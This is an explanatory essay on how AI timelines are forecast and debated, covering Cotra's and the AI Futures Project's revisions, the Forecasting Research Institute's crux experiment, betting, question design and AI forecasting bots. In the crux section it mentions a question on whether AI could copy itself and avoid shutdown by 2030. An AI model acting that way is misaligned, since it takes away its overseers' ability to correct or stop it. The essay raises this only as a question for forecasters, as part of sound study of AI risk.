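A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested social pressure as a third explanation. If Cotra had started with the right figure for algorithms, she might have adjusted other inputs until the date looked respectable again. Alexander replied that she had little freedom to do so, because hardly any studies of algorithmic progress existed. The commenter answered that when Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she listed about five changes that made her dates earlier, and none was a simple increase in algorithmic progress. She therefore had several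 ways to reach an earlier date in 2020, but this doesn't show that she chose her inputs to please anyone.

There is good reason to repair the faulty input first, rather than shift the next forecast by the size of the past error. Alexander judges that Cotra's conclusion was about twenty years too late. The corrected version of Davidson's model, which is of the same kind, already gives about 2030. Subtracting twenty years from that would give about 2010, which has already passed.

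### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project's frequent revisions to its dates raise a different problem, which is how to tell whether a forecaster who keeps changing their mind is learning or drifting. In the months before the group published *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an explosion in AI progress moved from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. By early 2026, his median for AI that matches top experts had moved later, to the end of 2030. The group's dates then started moving earlier.

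The table shows medians for an *automated coder*, meaning AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. The first two rows come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), and the third comes from the August update by Lifland and colleagues.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
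| Around January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

A forecaster can reasonably move a date earlier in one revision and later in the next. If they expect next month's evidence to make their date earlier, they should move it now. Yudkowsky says similarly in his dialogue that if he had expected an argument to persuade him, he would already have changed his mind. So nobody should be able to predict which way a good forecaster's probabilities will move on average. A long series of revisions in one direction suggests that the forecaster is reacting too slowly, though a short one may be chance. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would all go the same way a quarter of the time.

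The reasons for a revision are more informative than its direction. In April the group gave four main reasons, including a new version of METR's time horizon measure and new models that had continued the fast trend since 2024. Kokotajlo and Lifland also shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Outsiders can check most of the evidence for these changes.

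The fourth reason was more a matter of judgement. Kokotajlo had thought an automated coder would need a time horizon of three years at 80% success, but he lowered this to one year because one new model impressed him so much. Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, which at four months each brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of his whole revision. By comparison, Cotra attributed her 2022 revision mostly to further thought and conversation, and less to events. Such a revision may be right, but outsiders can hardly distinguish it from drift.

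By August, Lifland and colleagues had methods for forecasting the automated coder from time horizons, AI companies' revenue, and *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programming. The uplift method assumes that the gain above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the present uplift was 2, that the gain doubled every five months, and that the required uplift was 20. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This simple calculation gives May 2028, and the full model gave somewhat earlier dates.

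All three methods produced similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. But the methods used much of the same model, and he had chosen the inputs for all of them. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they might have unconsciously picked numbers that fitted their existing views. Because the three answers share a cause, they may count for little more than one, as with the four results in the Bayesian example.

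Lifland set his own date later than the model's, partly to allow for mistakes he didn't know about. He had done this with the group's previous model, choosing 2030 when it gave December 2028, and by August 2026 he was glad he had. He made a smaller adjustment the second time because the group had tested the new model better. Brendan Halstead also lowered his estimate of the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, citing unknown factors among other reasons.

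Less than three months later, METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress surprised them in the other direction. Yudkowsky had argued that an unknown mistake can make a date too early or too late. Moving the median later therefore requires a further reason. Lifland's was that the correction had seemed right before, but a single success is weak evidence. His range, which gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance of none until after October 2070, held up better than his median.

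In November, Lifland and colleagues revised their forecast before finding out why their model had been wrong. They kept only the model's simulated futures in which AI was already speeding up progress as much as METR's report implied. In these, the median date for AI that could replace a company's human researchers was February 2027. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The group also looked for the cause of the model's error but reached no firm conclusion.

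That order is defensible when new evidence seems strong and urgent, but it leaves the forecast vulnerable to errors in that evidence. METR's report influenced the revision most, so a correction to it could move the dates back. The simpler extrapolations reduce this risk somewhat, although several of them also draw on Anthropic's own data.

Anyone who tracks these revisions also has to check whether the question changed, because that could explain part of any apparent change of mind. In August the group decided that its dates would assume AI advances as fast as technically feasible, without a government slowdown. Some members had already been assuming this, but others may not have. The November update focused on replacing researchers instead of programmers.

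### Accurate forecasters and the long run

Another way to use the record is to adopt the best-scoring forecasters' views on the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this idea with data from the 2022 tournament, comparing participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers to the risks they had predicted for 2100. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

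Scores on short-range questions help little in choosing between a forecaster who gives a catastrophe from AI a 1% chance and one who gives it 20%. The superforecasters underestimated AI's mathematics scores and the experts did better, but that alone is not a good reason to discount the superforecasters' views on long-run risk or to trust the experts' views.

This result is limited because the 38 questions covered energy and weapons as well as AI, and someone who always expected little change would have done well on many of them, regardless of how well they understood AI. A relationship might still appear with harder questions or longer periods. When more questions close in 2030, the institute plans to check again whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views about the long run.

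## Which habits improve debate about timelines?

People who disagree about AI timelines often speculate about each other's motives instead of addressing the forecasts. They say that an executive predicts AGI soon to sell products, that a safety researcher does so out of fear, or that a sceptic likes being famous for contradicting everyone. Any of these may be true of a particular person, but none shows whether the forecast is right. It usually helps more to write questions that events can settle, track whose forecasts prove accurate, and look for facts that would change someone's mind. Even these habits have limits, as in 2023, when eight weeks of careful argument about AI risk barely brought two opposed groups closer together.

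### Arguments from motive

Each camp accuses the others of bias, and a reader who accepted every accusation could dismiss everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that many people become AI researchers because they already believe AI can change the world, and that their colleagues then reinforce the belief. They add that in AI safety circles, giving a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment. Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of the opposite error, favoring late timelines that suited its staff and their friends.

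Narayanan and Kapoor discuss only reasons forecasters might overestimate the risk. They leave out reasons for underestimating it because, in their view, people who want governments to restrict AI must justify their numbers. That is a reasonable way to assign the burden of proof, but it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

Readers can fairly consider a forecaster's motives when they have to take the forecast on trust. Suppose the head of an AI company predicts AGI within two years without giving reasons, and that people in that position would say this 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. The statement then multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises a 20% estimate to only 27%. If they would say it equally often either way, the statement is uninformative and the estimate should stay at 20%. It shouldn't fall, because a motive to exaggerate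 isn't evidence that the statement is false.

A forecaster's motive matters less when they publish their data and method, because critics can check those directly. The motive is still a good reason to look for results the forecaster left out. Critics can also test a claim that motive biases a forecaster against that forecaster's record. Company leaders' recent forecasts have predicted only slightly faster progress than occurred.

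### Turning "AGI is near" into a question

Two people can argue for years about whether "AGI is near" without having a specific disagreement, because both terms are vague. Sempere reports that one fellow forecaster knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI", and "near" could mean two years or twenty.

A usable question needs an ability, a threshold, a deadline and someone to judge the result. One possible ability comes from Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the authors of those two rival works wrote together. None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. "Reliably" needs a number, so the question might become:

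*By 31 December 2029, will an independent evaluator report that an AI agent booked the correct flight on ordinary airline websites in at least 990 of 1,000 attempts, without human help?*

The question should also include a rule for what happens if nobody runs the test. Each person can then give a probability, and by 2030 they will know the answer.

Even a carefully worded question can be ambiguous. Scott Alexander wanted to know whether a project to end respiratory infections would succeed, so he asked for the chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. He notes that "rate" could mean the number of colds or the number of people who catch one in a given year.

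Numbers make changes of opinion easier to follow. Hickman (2024), in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, gives the example of a Metaculus question from December 2021 on whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecast was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. During those weeks one headline said that Moscow probably wouldn't move, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and another headline said it would not happen. These statements are harder to compare than the percentages. However, Hickman worked for Metaculus and chose a case that turned out well for the site.

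People can still interpret the same number very differently. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought a techno-optimist's estimate should be about a thousand times lower.

The bigger problem is that a clear question may no longer be about what people care about. A flight-booking agent, for example, would not count as AGI. More than 1,300 Metaculus forecasters gave a combined 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought the definition was too weak to matter for policy. One remedy is to ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers into an index. Sempere likes this approach but warns that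 it costs more and that near-identical questions are dull to answer.

### Capability, adoption and consequences

"AGI is near" also mixes up what AI can do, how widely people use it and what happens as a result. Forecasting each one separately shows where people disagree, for example when they argue about whether AI will cause mass unemployment by 2033.

| Forecast | Nadia | Felix |
|---|---|---|
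| AI can do most office jobs by 2029 | 80% | 80% |
| Most large firms use it that way by 2031, if it can | 60% | 20% |
| Mass unemployment by 2033, if they do | 50% | 25% |
| All three | 24% | 4% |

Their final answers differ by a factor of six, although they agree completely about the technology. A survey of how firms use AI might settle their argument, but another benchmark result would not.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path further, into models, products, users' habits and changes to organisations or laws, and a delay can occur at any stage. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, hardly anyone was using them. Use rose dramatically only when GPT-5 began switching to them automatically. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

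There is little evidence that this habit improves accuracy, and most of it comes from cases such as Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, which was right about the technology and mostly wrong about its social effects. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also give an estimate that is too low. Felix's 4% leaves out every other route to mass unemployment, such as new firms that use AI from the start and drive the old ones out of business.

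### Keeping score in public

A forecaster who wants to learn from mistakes has to write down forecasts with probabilities and later grade all of them. Dan Luu, whom Sempere quotes, found that the more accurate futurists had deep knowledge of their subject and tended to learn from their errors. The inaccurate ones picked out a few successes and used them to promote their next predictions. This pattern among the people Luu studied doesn't prove that grading made the good ones accurate.

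In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), Dylan Matthews gives an example of how to review a single mistake honestly. In 2015, as a Vox journalist, he attended an effective altruism conference and wrote that the movement was letting speculation about AI distract it from helping poor people and animals. He now calls this extremely obviously wrong and tries to work out why he made the mistake.

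He identifies two rules of thumb that misled him. He assumed that if AI were so important, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. He also thought of himself as a "grumpy empiricist" and dismissed anything that took several leaps of imagination. Both rules are useful for judging many other claims, which is why he hadn't noticed the problem. He once would have dismissed predictions of 30% annual economic growth outright, but now responds to them with extreme scepticism.

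Matthews also decided to put much more trust in the people who took AI seriously in 2015. This step is riskier, because he judged them partly by the careers of people he happened to meet, and he now works for the renamed Open Philanthropy, which funds many people in that community. His better evidence is that two of its members, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, made accurate predictions at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025, although they greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Matthews admits that futurists in the 1990s went badly wrong with the same style of speculation.

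His 2015 article gave no probability, so nobody can say how wrong he was. De Neufville's change of mind about AI forecasters is easier to assess because his 2025 claim was more specific. He linked to that claim, said it had probably been true at the time, and explained that he had overrated the role of subjective judgement in forecasting.

### Combining forecasts and betting on them

A group can usually forecast better than its typical member if everyone writes down a forecast separately and the group takes the median, as happened in the 2022 tournament on existential risk. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Events happened about as often as the pooled forecasts implied, although some highly consequential areas showed a systematic bias.

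Combining forecasts does not remove a bias that the forecasters share, and it can reduce accuracy if most of them forecast poorly. In a summer 2026 contest between AI forecasting bots and human professionals, a team of the ten best bots nearly tied with the humans, but a team of all 274 bots did far worse (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

Betting gives people a reason to say what they really believe, but it works badly for transformative AI. Suppose Priya gives it a 60% chance by 2036 and Leo gives it 10%. An even bet of $1,000 should appeal to both. But Priya thinks that in a transformed world everyone will be rich or money will hardly matter, so $1,000 would be worth only a tenth as much to her. Her expected gain is:

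0.6 × $100 − 0.4 × $1,000 = −$340

She turns down a bet that she expects to win, and Leo may wrongly conclude that she doesn't believe her own forecast.

They can fix this by having Leo pay first. He gives Priya $1,000 now, and she pays him $2,000 in 2036 if AI hasn't transformed the world. She expects to repay 0.4 × $2,000, or $800. He expects to receive 0.9 × $2,000, or $1,800, which is more than the roughly $1,630 he would have after ten years at 5% interest. But Leo still has to trust Priya to pay a decade later.

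Priya and Leo could instead bet on a question that will be settled sooner, if they can find one they disagree about. Sempere was disappointed that a long series of debates about AI risk, which MIRI organised in late 2021, didn't lead to a string of $100,000 bets. Some participants had strong views about how AI would eventually turn out but not about the next few years.

### Looking for cruxes

A *crux* is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about a larger one. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes an experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 to find cruxes that events would settle by 2030. The institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and asked them to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

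The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The worried group were all subject experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy (which paid for the project) and by other effective altruists. Over eight weeks the participants read, debated online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
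|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even this small change had little to do with the discussion. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

The institute measured a crux by how much its answer would change a forecast. For example, someone who gives catastrophe a 25% chance might pick a question with a 20% chance of a "yes". A "yes" would lower their forecast to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by the chance of each answer, these forecasts must average to the original 25%. The institute rates such a question as 5–10% as informative as learning for certain whether the catastrophe happens.

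One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. It noted that a much better crux may not exist, because people who knew of one would probably already disagree less.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. Both groups also thought powerful AI was likely. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But they expected very different consequences. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

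The institute traced much of this to general views about the world. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group reasoned from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Another strong crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, perhaps because forecasters would take that as a sign of important new evidence.

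The experiment had only 22 participants, and the institute chose them because they disagreed. It still suggests that debate can show people where they disagree without bringing them to agree. That has some practical value. One participant thought a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

A workshop in July 2025 had a similar result. Members of the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. In a later joint essay, Kapoor and colleagues agreed that strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, would not be a normal technology if it arrived within ten years. They disagreed about whether it would arrive that soon.

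Rivals can agree and still be wrong, however. All five authors also expected that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently. If mathematics counts as science, the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations contradicted that forecast within a year.

### Objections to forecasting AI

Sempere complains that most forecasting questions about AI aren't tied to any decision. The Metaculus tournament, for example, asked how many papers on language processing would appear by 2030. A funder would learn more from a forecast of whether a particular safety research programme will succeed, but such questions are harder to write and judge. The questions that matter most, such as whether humanity will lose control of AI, may not be settled until it is too late to act. Sempere nevertheless concludes that forecasting does "OK" compared with the alternatives, such as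 trusting pundits.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is more fundamental, though it concerns probabilities of extinction rather than timelines. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Forecasters of extinction from AI have no similar past cases and no reliable theory, so their numbers are guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't base costly policies on them.

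Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record can't justify such guesses. Suppose one forecaster always states the true probability and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts for Brier scores to show with 95% confidence which forecaster is better.

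That figure assumes that the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, much of the luck would cancel out, and about 80,000 questions would be enough. About 800 of those would be about events with a chance below 1%, but none of these events would be human extinction, so the main point still holds.

Hickman replies that everyone who recommends a policy is relying on a forecast, whether or not they state it. When Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, for example, she asks by how much. A reader of their essay similarly argued that if the risk is so uncertain, policies should also work well in the case that it is high. These replies show that nobody can avoid forecasting, but they don't make the forecasts more reliable.

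The two sides are closer on timelines than they seem. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, and accept that success in forecasting some milestones is evidence of skill in forecasting others.

They are more pessimistic about settling the larger dispute, because people with opposed worldviews interpret the same facts differently. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, many disappointed users became more sympathetic to *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor told them this was a mistake, because the paper predicts slow effects even if capabilities improve quickly, and said that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't count against it either. A view that no new model can affect is hard to test with benchmarks, but it can be tested by how fast AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor have also made at least one firm prediction about capability, which is that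 AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because they think skilled people are already nearly as accurate as chance allows.

### Can AI forecasters help?

That prediction has held so far, but only just. An AI forecaster is usually a general language model with added software that breaks a question into parts, searches for news and combines several answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that in May, AI systems matched superforecasters on questions drawn from data series, such as prices. By July, a system from Cassi AI ranked slightly above them on questions from prediction platforms, which more often require judgement about one-off events. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate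 how they would have done on newer questions.

In Wilson's contest in summer 2026, ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. Even in 2026, four of the professionals finished above every individual bot.

AI forecasts are also cheap and fast. Alexander's question about colds cost him $8 and took five minutes. One system gave a 7% chance, another gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. De Neufville, who works with one of the companies that build such systems, thinks their main benefit may be that people can ask follow-up questions. Someone making a decision needs to know why an event is likely and what would change its chances, and a team of human forecasters is usually too slow and expensive to explain this.

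There is less reason to trust these systems on AI itself. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six language models about scientific advances that occurred after their training data ended. The models did no better than chance at predicting whether an advance would happen, and their typical predicted dates were between four months and more than two years too late. In a separate example from April 2026, the best score on a test of computer use was 79.6%, and every model predicted a later date for reaching 83% than the actual one in May, when a new model passed that mark.

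Some of this lateness comes from the choice of questions. The scored dates all concerned advances that had already happened, so any forecaster who allowed for possible delay would look late. On yes-or-no questions about a hundred AI-related events, people answered 73% correctly, while GPT-4o, given the same information, answered 52.5% correctly. But GPT-4o is an old model, and the best forecasting systems are much more elaborate.

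Language models can make the opposite mistake when they extend a series of numbers. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested them on quantities that grew faster and faster before the trend broke, such as epidemics and house prices before the 2000s crash. More capable models made worse long-range forecasts because their high estimates followed the growth too far. When growth was linear, the more capable models did better, even if a crash followed. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 extended a series from Brazil's hyperinflation of the 1980s. Its response included the possibility that a currency reform might end the inflation, but its forecast still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

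This matters for AI timelines because many measures of AI are growing exponentially and could level off. Merrill and colleagues also found that yes-or-no questions tend to hide the problem, because they don't penalise an estimate for being far too high. ForecastBench planned to add questions about full ranges in autumn 2026.

Agreement among AI systems also adds little evidence. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models a question from AI Impacts' survey. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for human researchers. Kauk thinks the models were probably reproducing their training data, including published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The median answer from ten chatbots may therefore mostly reflect old human opinions.

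Alexander asked two AI forecasting systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centres. One gave it a 1% chance and the other 2.2%. His own movement had put much of its money and energy into achieving such a treaty, and he decided that the question was probably outside what the systems were good at. He had some grounds, since AI experts have outperformed superforecasters on AI before. But his essay also predicted that other people would reject AI forecasts that challenged their views, and he admitted that it was "a bad look" to do the same the first time the systems seriously challenged his own.
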